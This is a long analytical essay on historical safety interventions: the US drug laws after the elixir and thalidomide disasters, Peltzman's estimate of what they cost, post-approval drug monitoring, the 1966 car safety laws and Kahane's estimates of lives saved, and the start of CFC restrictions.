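The objection is right that Congress used a safety disaster to pass a rule about effectiveness that it had been considering for other reasons. But it overlooks how thalidomide reached Americans. Merrell's pills injured ten children while the drug was still experimental and the company was distributing it as it liked. Merrell sent its first warning, in December 1961, to only the 37 doctors named in its application. The FDA did not learn of the other doctors until it asked for a full list in April. Many of the patients did not know the drug was experimental. The new rules required companies to tell the FDA which doctors were testing a drug and to report alarming side effects at once. These rules would probably not have kept thalidomide out of trials, but they would have made the trials smaller and the recall faster.

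Even these rules needed people to enforce them. Kelsey mentions that a later drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, again reached large numbers of doctors before the FDA knew who they were.

### The cost in new drugs

The stricter law also had drawbacks. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs that contain a single compound nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

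To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman, who turned to car safety rules two years later, assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market and work each year to close part of the gap between that number and what they already have. The number they want depends on the size of the market. Leaving out random variation, the model is:

$$n_t = a + bX_{t-2} + cP_{t-2} - kN_{t-1}$$

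Here $n_t$ is the number of new drugs in year $t$, and $N_{t-1}$ is the number introduced up to the year before. $X$ and $P$ are the logarithms of prescriptions sold and of spending on doctors, each averaged over three years centred on year $t-2$, because a drug took about two years to develop. Peltzman estimated the constants from the years 1948 to 1962. His estimate of $k$ was 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The model accounted for most of the rises and falls in that period, including a steep fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number averaged 25 fewer, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

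A comparison with Britain supported the same conclusion. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but 48% fewer in 1966–71.

Peltzman then used data on sales and prices to estimate the value of the missing drugs, measured by how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for new drugs than they did pay. This benefit fell by about $42 million a year for each year's new drugs. Since a drug is useful for many years, each year of the law cost consumers about $420 million in present value. Peltzman subtracted the money that people no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. If many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors should have stopped prescribing them with experience, but these drugs had kept their market share four years after their introduction. Peltzman concluded that the waste had been trivial and that the law's net cost was $330 million to $400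 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

The article leaves out drug safety, so this net cost does not include any injuries the law prevented. It also assumes that doctors and patients can tell within four years whether a drug works. Often they can't, because many patients get better without treatment, which is why researchers run controlled trials. Peltzman tried to answer this objection by checking which drugs expert committees had chosen for state assistance programmes. Illinois listed 31 per cent of the drugs introduced before the law and 27 per cent of those introduced after it. California's figures were 43 and 29 per cent. If the law had been screening out useless drugs, the committees should have chosen a larger share of the later ones. The lower shares count against the law, although such committees also consider price and may be slow to add new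 products.

A later review of older drugs, by contrast, found that many were ineffective. The 1962 amendments applied to products already on sale, and the National Academy of Sciences recruited panels of experts to examine those approved since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had judged about a thousand of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman's main estimate left out, but a thousand still seems too many to call the problem trivial.

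The amendments may not have caused the whole fall in new drugs. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious even if Congress had done nothing. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the number of new drugs per dollar of research in the United States and Britain. During the 1960s it had fallen about sixfold in the United States, but also about threefold in Britain. Research was evidently becoming less productive for reasons that had little to do with American law. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the amendments still had a large effect, roughly halving the research productivity that remained.

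Hooper and Henderson nevertheless use Peltzman's figures to suggest that Americans may have about 60 per cent fewer good new drugs than they otherwise would. They add that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion by the early 2010s. A law passed in 1962 could explain a sudden increase, but not, by itself, one that continued for fifty years. *Need for NAMs*, a July 2026 review of why drug candidates fail, mentions that strict rules may also lead companies to choose their candidates more carefully, a possible benefit that such figures don't measure.

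*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) supports the general concern with newer cases. After the FDA lowered barriers for makers of generic drugs in 2017, more of them entered the market and prices fell. The rapid approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. Mulligan also argues that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unsafe ones that the FDA does not control. These cases show that slow approval can do harm, but not that companies should be free to sell drugs without evidence that they work, since the Covid vaccines went through large trials first.

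### What approval misses

Trials before approval can't find every danger. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and it seriously harms one user in 10,000, there is about a three-in-four chance that the trials will include no case. In 2017 a team led by Nicholas Downing reported on 222 new medicines that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third had a significant new safety problem after approval, typically about four years later. Most of these problems led to new warnings, and only three of the medicines were withdrawn.

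Someone therefore has to keep watching for harm after a drug goes on sale. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) traces this work from doctors' letters in medical journals to today's electronic registries. The letter that alerted Kelsey to nerve damage was an example of the older method. Individual reports are most useful when the harm is rare and striking, like missing limbs, and much less useful when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common.

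The painkiller Vioxx showed how serious this limitation is. Merck began selling it in 1999, and many of its users were older patients with arthritis, so when one of them had a heart attack, the doctor had no particular reason to suspect the drug. Only a comparison of large groups could reveal the extra risk. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it could prevent bowel growths found more heart attacks and strokes among the people taking it. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This estimate is uncertain because they calculated it from risks seen in studies rather than by counting patients, but even a tenth of the lower figure would far exceed the American toll of the elixir and thalidomide together.

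Vioxx had passed every test that the 1938 and 1962 laws required. Asterisk's reviewer says the FDA was slow to act as evidence against the drug mounted. The share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2006.

Kelsey spent much of her later career on a part of the system that attracts even less attention, checking whether doctors had carried out their trials honestly. Her staff compared patients' records with the data sent to the FDA, found that some doctors had falsified results, and could bar them from receiving experimental drugs. Although no single inspection made medicines safe, every approval depended on such records being reliable.

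Diethylene glycol, the solvent that killed Massengill's customers, still kills people. *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* (2025) describes how more than 300 children, most of them under five, died around 2022 in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia after taking cough syrups that contained it and a related chemical. *Diethylene glycol* (2025) lists earlier poisonings in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria. In the recent cases the poison was a contaminant, so approving the recipe could not have kept it out. Preventing these deaths requires manufacturers to test each batch of ingredients and inspectors to check that they do.

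That work depends on staff and money. Asterisk reports that the FDA's workforce more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, largely because companies paid fees for reviews, and that in recent years it has reviewed new drugs faster than any other regulator. The agency then lost an estimated 15 per cent of its employees to the staff cuts of 2025, and more have resigned since, leaving fewer people to carry out the same laws. In *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, Herder (2023) draws on interviews with senior officials about drugs approved through a faster route. Herder argues that the agency has become less committed to scientific rigour, and that reformers who concentrate on one notorious drug overlook this.

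### Passing the laws and preventing the harm

The timing of both laws depended on disasters, which don't count as interventions because they weren't deliberate attempts to make medicines safer. The deliberate work was the years of drafting and campaigning that gave Congress a bill to pass. The leak to *The Washington Post* in 1962 was probably decisive in getting the law passed that session. It is much less likely to have decided whether the United States would ever pass a stricter law, since Britain passed one by another route within six years. The leak probably brought the law forward by several years, though the number of injuries this prevented is unknown.

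The case for a decisive intervention is stronger for thalidomide itself. A few officials kept it off the American market for fourteen months and prevented injuries to hundreds of children, perhaps as many as a thousand. Kelsey contributed more than anyone else at the FDA. But she was using powers granted by a 1938 Act of Congress. Had it not passed, Merrell could have started selling the drug in 1960 without asking anyone. The people who campaigned for the Act therefore deserve part of the credit, though they could not have foreseen this success.

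Dispersed effort provided more of the protection in the other cases. In 1937, hundreds of inspectors, doctors and local officials recovered enough poison to kill thousands of people, under a law that barely allowed it. Since 1962, people have found dangers like that of Vioxx through trials, reports and inspections that continue while a drug is on sale. It is still uncertain whether the 1962 amendments reduced the total harm from medicines. They gave reviewers better evidence and more control over trials, but they also delayed or prevented some useful drugs, and nobody has measured both effects well enough to compare them.

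## What made cars and roads safer?

By 1964 car crashes had killed about 1.5 million Americans, but only a few at a time, so Congress never faced a single disaster like the elixir. The federal government regulated the safety of trains, ships and aircraft but left cars to the states. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for every new car. Months earlier, General Motors had admitted hiring detectives to investigate a critic, the young lawyer Ralph Nader. Nader probably helped make the law stronger, but other people had done much of the preparation, and his admirers are wrong to give him all the credit for it. The law's share of the improvement in safety since then is also a good deal smaller than these admirers suppose. They attribute most of the improvement to it.

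### How the 1966 laws came about

Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, argued that manufacturers blamed drivers for deaths that better-designed cars would have prevented. Researchers had been collecting the evidence for more than twenty years. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, began work at Cornell University in 1942 on why some people live through falls and crashes that kill others. A Cornell team later gathered injury reports from police and doctors, and found that people thrown out of a car were several times as likely to die as those who stayed inside. Manufacturers began fitting stronger door latches in 1956. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds to find out how sudden a stop a person in a harness could survive. Surgeons who operated on injured drivers wrote to medical journals asking for padded dashboards and belts.

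Politicians were also working on car safety before the book came out. Wisconsin required front seat belts in new cars starting with the 1962 models, other states followed, and in 1964 manufacturers made front lap belts standard. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, had been holding hearings on car safety since 1956. Congress passed his bill on seat belt standards in 1963, and in 1964 it passed an Act that barred the government from buying cars without approved safety devices. *The Changing Federal Role* (2024), a history from the Federal Highway Administration, lists the 17 devices that officials chose in June 1965 for the government's 1967 models. They included padded dashboards, double brake systems and steering columns designed to absorb an impact. Roberts had lost his seat by then, but General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors put energy-absorbing columns in the 1967 cars they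 sold to the public.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the government's role in traffic safety in March 1965, eight months before Nader's book came out. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), his subcommittee questioned 46 witnesses over a year, with Nader as an unpaid adviser. As governor of Connecticut, Ribicoff had suspended the licences of speeding drivers and claimed success when the state's road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956. The social scientists Donald Campbell and Laurence Ross later showed that 1955 had been an unusually bad year, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

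Few people noticed the book at first. Its best-known chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that Nader said easily went out of control. (Government engineers later tested the Corvair and found that it handled no worse than its rivals.) Then it emerged that General Motors had hired detectives to follow Nader. In March 1966 the company's president, James Roche, apologised to the subcommittee. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* reported that Roche said the company had acted without his knowledge. Ribicoff told Nader that the detectives "haven't found a damn thing wrong with you", and the book became a bestseller. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed the Senate by 76 to 0 and the House by 365 to 0.

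The Act banned the sale of new cars that did not meet federal standards and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. A companion law, the Highway Safety Act, required a uniform road safety programme for the states, including driver licensing, vehicle inspection and crash investigation. William Haddon, a doctor from New York State's health department who had studied crashes the way epidemiologists study disease, was the first head of the new safety agency, which later became NHTSA. In January 1967 he issued twenty standards. Congress had told the agency to begin with existing standards, so it drew heavily on the government's purchasing list and the work of the industry's own engineers.

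Some federal law would probably have passed even without Nader or the detectives. Yearly road deaths had risen from 36,285 in 1961 to 50,894 in 1966, and President Johnson had proposed a bill. But the Levin Center says Johnson's bill allowed six years for issuing standards, and Ribicoff complained that manufacturers would sell fifty million unregulated cars in the meantime. The scandal made the industry hard to defend, and the final law was much stricter than Johnson's bill.

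Kahane's yearly estimates of lives saved give a rough idea of how much a delay would have mattered. If every improvement in cars had arrived two years later, the number of lives saved by 1980 would have been the number actually saved by 1978, about 8,800 fewer. The true difference would have been smaller, because manufacturers were already fitting some of the features. By this estimate, the scandal saved thousands of lives, which is a large effect for one book and one company's blunder but a small part of the total.

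### Deaths per mile before and after 1966

The next table gives deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The rates for years before 2021 come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), and those for 2021 and 2025 come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

| Period | Rate at start | Rate at end | Average change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
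| 1925–1946 | 16.98 | 9.35 | −2.8% |
| 1946–1961 | 9.35 | 4.92 | −4.2% |
| 1961–1966 | 4.92 | 5.50 | +2.3% |
| 1966–1976 | 5.50 | 3.25 | −5.1% |
| 1976–1984 | 3.25 | 2.58 | −2.8% |
| 1984–1992 | 2.58 | 1.75 | −4.7% |
| 1992–2014 | 1.75 | 1.08 | −2.2% |
| 2014–2021 | 1.08 | 1.38 | +3.6% |
| 2021–2025 | 1.38 | 1.10 | −5.5% |

The rate's fall in the decade after the law looks impressive compared with the five years before it, but less so compared with the fifteen years after the Second World War. Over the longest periods, the rate fell equally fast before and after the law, by an average of 2.7 per cent a year from 1925 to 1966 and from 1966 to 2025.

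The law may still have had an effect. The easiest improvements may have come first, in which case keeping up the same percentage improvement for another sixty years took more effort. The rise from 1961 to 1966 might also mean that the earlier progress had run out, but it more likely happened because the large generation born after the war began to drive in the early 1960s. Teenagers have far more fatal crashes than other drivers, so an influx of them would raise the rate for some years, and it would fall again as they grew older.

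Supporters of the law have sometimes ignored the earlier trend. The Levin Center repeats a claim by the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, that the legal changes saved more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. Multiplying each year's mileage by the 1966 death rate and subtracting the actual deaths gives almost exactly that number. The claim therefore credits the laws with the entire fall in the death rate since 1966.

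### Kahane's 613,501 lives

Kahane's estimate is less than a fifth of the campaigners' figure. It starts with the government's records of fatal crashes, which cover every such crash since 1975. Suppose the records show that 100 people died wearing seat belts in a type of crash where belts halve the risk of death. Without belts, 200 would have died, so belts must have saved another 100 people in similar crashes. Kahane calls this "a leap of faith", since nobody can identify those 100 survivors. Kahane's model makes the same inference for each safety feature in each car, and an extension of the model covers 1960 to 1974. The model includes a feature only if crash data show a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

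Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 115 lives in 1960, when a few people wore lap belts, and 27,621 in 2012. In 2012, seat belts saved 15,485, frontal air bags 2,930 and energy-absorbing steering assemblies 2,407. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, saved 1,362, although only about a fifth of vehicles on the road had it. NHTSA's official figure for belts is lower, 12,174, because the agency estimates how many more people would have died if nobody had worn a belt but cars had otherwise stayed the same. Kahane's estimate also assumes that cars lacked the newer safety features.

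Kahane's model assumes that people would have driven just as far, and in the same way, in cars from 1960, but he doubts this. Without the safer cars, deaths of people in cars and light trucks would have approached 61,000 a year at their peak, and the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits. Some people would have stayed at home on Saturday nights instead of driving. So 613,501 is probably an overestimate of how many more people would have died.

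The full version of Kahane's study also estimates how much of the improvement had nothing to do with vehicles. Deaths of people in cars and light trucks, per mile travelled, fell by 81 per cent from 1960 to 2012, or from 100 to 19 if the 1960 rate is set at 100. Safer vehicles and wider use of belts alone would have reduced the rate to 44. Other factors alone would therefore have reduced it to 43, because 44 per cent of 43 is 19. Kahane's other factors include better roads, less drunk driving and better medicine, as well as changes in who drives and where.

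Vehicles and all other factors thus contributed about equally, but at different times. By 1983 the index for other factors had fallen to 51, while the vehicle index was still 87. Over the next 29 years the vehicle index halved to 44, and the index for other factors fell only to 43.

Most of the steep fall just after 1966 therefore came from sources other than the new standards. In 1975 many cars built before the standards were still in use, and vehicle technology prevented only about 9 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in cars and light trucks. The post-war generation was reaching its late twenties, more women were driving, and builders were completing many of the interstate highways. The energy crisis that began in late 1973 also cut travel and led to a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour.

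### Seat belts and the laws on wearing them

The most important device in Kahane's list, the three-point seat belt, came from Volvo, which had no legal obligation to provide it. Nils Bohlin, who had designed aircraft ejector seats, joined the Swedish company in 1958 and designed the belt to fasten with one hand beside the hip. Volvo made it standard in the front seats of cars for its Nordic markets in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of about 28,000 Swedish crashes in which no one wearing the belt had died at speeds below about 60 miles an hour.

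DeHaven and Roger Griswold had patented such a belt in the United States in the early 1950s, before Bohlin designed his, but its buckle sat over the stomach and was awkward to use. Somebody would probably have improved it within a decade or so. Volvo was unusual in fitting its belt without waiting for customers to ask for it, and in letting competitors copy it. Ford had advertised safety features in 1956, and many people in the industry took its disappointing sales that year as proof that safety did not sell.

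American standards required shoulder belts in the front seats of cars from 1968, but most people didn't wear them. Manufacturers fitted the 1974 models with an interlock that prevented the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, explains how the interlock came about as a side effect of a court case. NHTSA had wanted air bags or automatic belts, which would protect people without any action on their part. In 1972 a court rejected the agency's crash test for those devices but left the interlock as a way to comply. Safety campaigners believed the interlock might save ten thousand lives a year. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned it, along with any warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

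Belt use then declined, and the lives saved each year stayed between 4,000 and 4,900 from 1978 to 1984. In street surveys of the early 1980s, only about one driver in seven was wearing a belt. New York's law requiring belt use took effect in December 1984, and about thirty states had similar laws within four years. The estimated number of lives saved rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, the steepest rise in the period.

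Part of this increase came from people driving more in 1988, which meant there were more deaths to prevent. If vehicle technology had prevented the same share of potential deaths in 1988 as in 1984, it would have saved about 6,200 people in cars and light trucks instead of 11,200. The other 5,000 are a fairer measure of the change, and belt use explains most of them. Actual deaths in these vehicles still rose from 30,177 to 34,245, so the death count alone would have made the laws look like a failure.

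The states passed these laws partly because of a federal decision. In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered manufacturers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but promised to cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population adopted adequate belt laws by April 1989. Manufacturers wanted to avoid the cost of air bags, so they paid for a campaign for belt laws in the state capitals. Too few of the resulting laws met Dole's conditions, so the order stood, and the country got belt laws as well as cars with air bags or automatic belts. Dole could make that threat only because the 1966 Act had given the government power over car design.

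Not all belt laws depended on the American Act. The Australian state of Victoria required people to wear belts in 1970, and Sweden did the same for front seats in 1975. Many American cars already had belts by then. If American belt laws had come ten years earlier and saved even 3,000 lives a year, they would have prevented 30,000 deaths. In the interlock dispute, the device worked but motorists refused to accept it, which no inventor could have solved.

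### Do safer cars make people drive more dangerously?

Peltzman, whose study of drug laws had appeared two years earlier, made a more fundamental objection to car safety standards in a 1975 article, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. Drivers gain something from taking risks, such as arriving sooner, and they accept some danger in return. If a belt or padded dashboard makes a crash less likely to kill them, fast driving becomes less costly, so they will do more of it. Deaths per mile are the product of two quantities:

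$$\text{deaths per mile} = \text{crashes per mile} \times \text{deaths per crash}$$

If safer cars reduce deaths per crash by 20 per cent, a 25 per cent increase in crashes cancels the benefit. Pedestrians would be worse off, because seat belts don't protect them.

To test this, Peltzman built a statistical model of road deaths from 1947 to 1965. It included incomes, alcohol consumption, driving speeds, the number of young drivers and the cost of having an accident. He used it to predict how many people would have died from 1966 to 1972 without regulation. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required devices, but Peltzman found no overall reduction. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and there were more non-fatal accidents. He concluded that drivers had offset almost all of the benefit.

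Kahane's later figures suggest another explanation. In his model, vehicle technology saved 2,226 lives in 1972, when about 55,600 people died on the roads, so it reduced deaths by about 4 per cent. Peltzman was right that the reduction implied by the engineering studies had not happened, but the main reason may be that most cars on the road were still old and most people weren't wearing belts. An effect that small could easily be less than the error in a model fitted to nineteen years of data.

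The belt laws of the 1980s offered a better test, because millions of people became safer in cars they already owned. If they had responded by driving recklessly, they would probably have hit more pedestrians. About 7,000 pedestrians died in 1984 and slightly fewer in 1988, even though Americans drove 18 per cent more miles in 1988. A decline in drunk driving could have hidden a small increase in recklessness, but not one large enough to cancel the effect of the belts.

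When Newfoundland introduced a seat belt law in 1982, Adrian Lund and Paul Zador observed driving directly. They measured speed, following distance, and behaviour at traffic lights and turns, and compared the results with those in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Newfoundland's drivers took no more risks than before. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used surveys of belt use across American states and also found no significant sign of riskier driving. But they found that belts had saved fewer lives than NHTSA's estimates implied, so Peltzman's doubts about official figures had some basis.

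Drivers do seem to take more risks when they can feel the difference a safety device makes. In an experiment with Munich taxis, drivers whose cars had antilock brakes had about as many accidents as those without them, and observers who did not know which cars had the brakes rated the driving in those cars as worse. Kahane's list of features that save lives does not include antilock brakes for cars. Drivers notice better brakes every day, but a steering column that collapses in a crash doesn't encourage them to drive faster because they don't feel any difference in normal driving.

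### Alcohol, roads and ambulances

Kahane's model estimates only the lives saved by changes to vehicles, so estimates for other measures have to come from other studies. No single study reliably separates the effects of those measures. The available estimates overlap, much as those for belts and air bags do, so adding them would count some lives twice.

Campaigns against drunk driving grew quickly after Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980. A drunk driver had killed her thirteen-year-old daughter in California that year. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 all of them had complied. NHTSA estimates that drinking-age laws saved about 32,000 lives from 1975 to 2017, or roughly 750 a year.

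The fall in drunk driving had a larger total effect. Kahane reports that crashes involving a driver over the legal limit caused more than 40 per cent of road deaths in 1984 and 31 per cent in 2012. If the share had remained at 40 per cent and other deaths had been the same, about 5,000 more people would have died in 2012, a third of the number saved by seat belts. Some of the decline came from an ageing population and women's larger share of driving, but local police also contributed a great deal. A review published in 2002 found that roadside breath testing typically reduced alcohol-related crashes by about a fifth. Such testing works only while officers keep doing it.

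The largest road project was the interstate network, which Congress funded in 1956 mainly for traffic and defence. Interstates separate opposing lanes and have no junctions where cars cross each other's path. In 1961 President Kennedy cited a forecast that the finished network would save at least 4,000 lives a year. Smaller repairs also helped. According to the Federal Highway Administration, a programme begun in 1964 asked states to find places with unusually many accidents and fix them, for example by widening a bridge or installing a guardrail. In its first year 33 states planned 182 such projects at a cost of nearly $42 million.

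Individual road designs can have very large effects. Richard Retting and colleagues estimated that injury crashes fell by 76 per cent at 24 American junctions after engineers converted them to roundabouts. But Robert Noland compared all fifty states from 1984 to 1997 and found that wider lanes and other general upgrades had not reduced deaths and might have increased them. Drivers go faster on a road that looks safer, which is Peltzman's argument again. Roundabouts avoid this problem by forcing drivers to slow down.

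Medical care for crash victims was poor in 1966. Undertakers ran about half of the country's ambulance services, since a hearse was one of the few vehicles in which a patient could lie flat. The Highway Safety Act provided money to improve ambulance services, and states later organised trauma systems that send badly injured people to specially equipped hospitals. Avery Nathens and colleagues (2000) found that such a system had no effect on crash deaths for its first ten years, but had reduced them by about 8 per cent after fifteen. If that figure held for the whole country, trauma systems would have saved around 3,000 people in 2012.

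Crash deaths could be reduced further. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, blood transfusions before arrival at hospital reduce deaths among patients with severe bleeding by 37 per cent. The agency doesn't say how many crash victims this could help.

### The agency after its first rules

Beyond Haddon's standards, Congress expected in 1966 that the agency would force manufacturers to develop safety technology they would not have pursued on their own. The agency tried for a few years, but Mashaw and Harfst report that from 1968 to 1978 it lost six of the ten court cases over its rules. The judges wanted evidence that a new device worked in real traffic, which was hard to get before anyone had installed it. No major new standard took effect for cars between 1974 and 1986. Clarence Ditlow, a safety campaigner, told Congress that the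 agency had issued more standards in its first five years than in the next forty.

NHTSA turned instead to recalls of defective vehicles, which courts readily upheld. In some recent years it has recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new. The safety benefit is doubtful, because the best studies attribute no more than one per cent of crashes to manufacturing defects. When the agency returned to writing rules around 2000, it mostly required things that manufacturers were already doing or planning, such as installing electronic stability control. Such rules still reach the last few models whose makers would not have acted voluntarily, but the rules deserve little credit for the technology.

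In 1979 the agency also began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 miles an hour, 5 more than the legal test required, and publishing the results. Manufacturers could still sell a car that did badly. Kahane later found that when two cars collided head-on and both drivers wore belts, the driver of the car with a good score was 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die than the driver of the car with a poor one. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added a test in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. Most manufacturers soon redesigned their cars to pass. By then many buyers cared about safety, and published scores let them compare cars without understanding the engineering.

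### Sweden and the American states

In 1970 Swedish roads were more dangerous than American ones, with about 5.7 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles compared with 4.85. Sweden's rate has since fallen by more than 90 per cent, to less than 0.5, and the American rate by 77 per cent, to 1.10. At Sweden's current rate, about 15,000 Americans would have died in crashes in 2025 instead of 36,640.

Swedes drive much the same kinds of car, so vehicles explain little of the gap. Sweden enforces a very low alcohol limit and uses many speed cameras. It has also put cable barriers down the middle of busy country roads, which reduced deaths on those roads by about three-quarters. Sweden's road death rate had already fallen by about three-quarters between 1970 and 1997, when parliament decided that no one should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. People often credit that decision, known as Vision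 Zero, for Sweden's safer roads.

Leonard Evans, a traffic researcher who had worked at General Motors for three decades, concluded from such comparisons that American policy had failed. From 1972 to 2011, road deaths fell by 41 per cent in the United States and by 81 per cent in the Netherlands. Evans blamed Nader's followers and American lawyers for concentrating on vehicles and defects while other countries changed how people drove. His conclusion suits his former employer, but the comparison is hard to dismiss. It is weaker evidence that the 1966 laws were to blame, because one of the two laws was about drivers and roads, and Americans who rebelled against a seat belt interlock might have rejected speed cameras even without Nader's writing.

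Swedish drivers probably benefited from the American vehicle standards too, because Volvo and Saab exported to the United States and had to meet them. Sweden's faster progress therefore does not show that the standards were useless. Sweden set up its own road safety agency in 1968, and deaths peaked in many rich countries at around the same time. This suggests that the United States would also have started regulating cars by the early 1970s.

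Federal car standards are the same in every American state, so they cannot explain why death rates differ between states. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 New Mexico had 1.59 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, almost three times the rate of 0.57 in Massachusetts. Massachusetts has denser cities and slower traffic, so New Mexico could not simply copy it.

Driving can also get worse even as cars improve. The national death rate rose by 24 per cent from 2019 to 2021, during the Covid pandemic, then fell year on year for fifteen quarters in a row. In the first half of 2026 an estimated 16,750 people died, and the rate was 1.02, down from 1.05 in the first half of 2025.

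### Were the 1966 laws decisive?

In Kahane's model, features built into the car other than belts, air bags and child seats saved about 231,000 lives by 2012. Energy-absorbing steering assemblies and better door locks accounted for over half of these. Manufacturers had started to improve both before any federal standard applied, but the Vehicle Safety Act required them in every car, including the cheapest, and barred companies from removing them to save money. The Act probably achieved this several years sooner than the market or a weaker law would have. For those features, it fits the definition of a decisive intervention, though the number of lives it saved depends on how quickly manufacturers would have acted on their own.

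The Act was not decisive in the overall fall in deaths per mile. The rate had already been falling for decades, and about half of the later improvement came from changes outside the vehicle. Seat belts saved more lives than all the built-in features combined, and saving most of those lives depended on state laws, police officers and the habits of millions of drivers.

The record only partly supports the view that the Act mattered because it created an agency that could go on issuing rules. The agency wrote most of its important standards in its first seven years or so, and courts and Congress then stopped it from forcing much new technology. Its largest later success was Dole's threat to require air bags, which helped to produce belt laws that the agency had no power to pass. Dole could make that threat eighteen years after the scandal, when few voters were still thinking about Nader and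 the detectives, because the Act had created a permanent regulator.

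## What ended the use of CFCs?

Emissions of CFCs were rising fast when governments agreed to limit them, whereas road deaths per mile had been falling for most of the forty years before Congress began to regulate cars. In September 1987 twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calculates from UN data that production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

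Such a sharp reversal makes the treaty look decisive, and the evidence suggests that the treaty and its later amendments did change a great deal. Some economists have argued, however, that the treaty changed little at first, because its signatories would have made the early cuts anyway. There is less evidence that everything depended on what a few negotiators did in 1987.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

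Chemists working for General Motors chose CFCs as refrigerants in 1928 because they don't burn, corrode metal or poison people. DuPont, an American chemical company, perfected their manufacture. It and its competitors later sold CFCs for many other uses, such as propelling hairspray, making foam and cleaning circuit boards.

Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

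$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then passes it to a free oxygen atom. The chlorine is left unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Because some CFCs last for more than a century, the amount in the air can keep rising for decades even if emissions stay level.

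### The 1974 warning and the boycott

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned of this danger in the journal *Nature* in 1974. Other scientists had already found parts of the explanation. In 1971 James Lovelock had reported that CFCs were accumulating in the air. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust, had worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but they knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere. DuPont had invited other manufacturers to a meeting in 1972 to discuss what happened to the gases after release.

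Somebody else would therefore probably have made the connection within a few years, but even a short delay could have been harmful. According to *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009), CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17 per cent a year, doubling every four to six years.

At a press conference organised with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, Molina and Rowland also called for a boycott and a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. Spray cans then accounted for about half of the world's emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does. The industry bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

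*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how the industry's resistance broke down. Many shoppers stopped buying CFC sprays, and Oregon and a few cities moved to ban them. SC Johnson, a maker of household products, switched to other propellants and advertised the change, and Gillette soon offered alternatives too. Almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Sweden and several other countries also passed restrictions.

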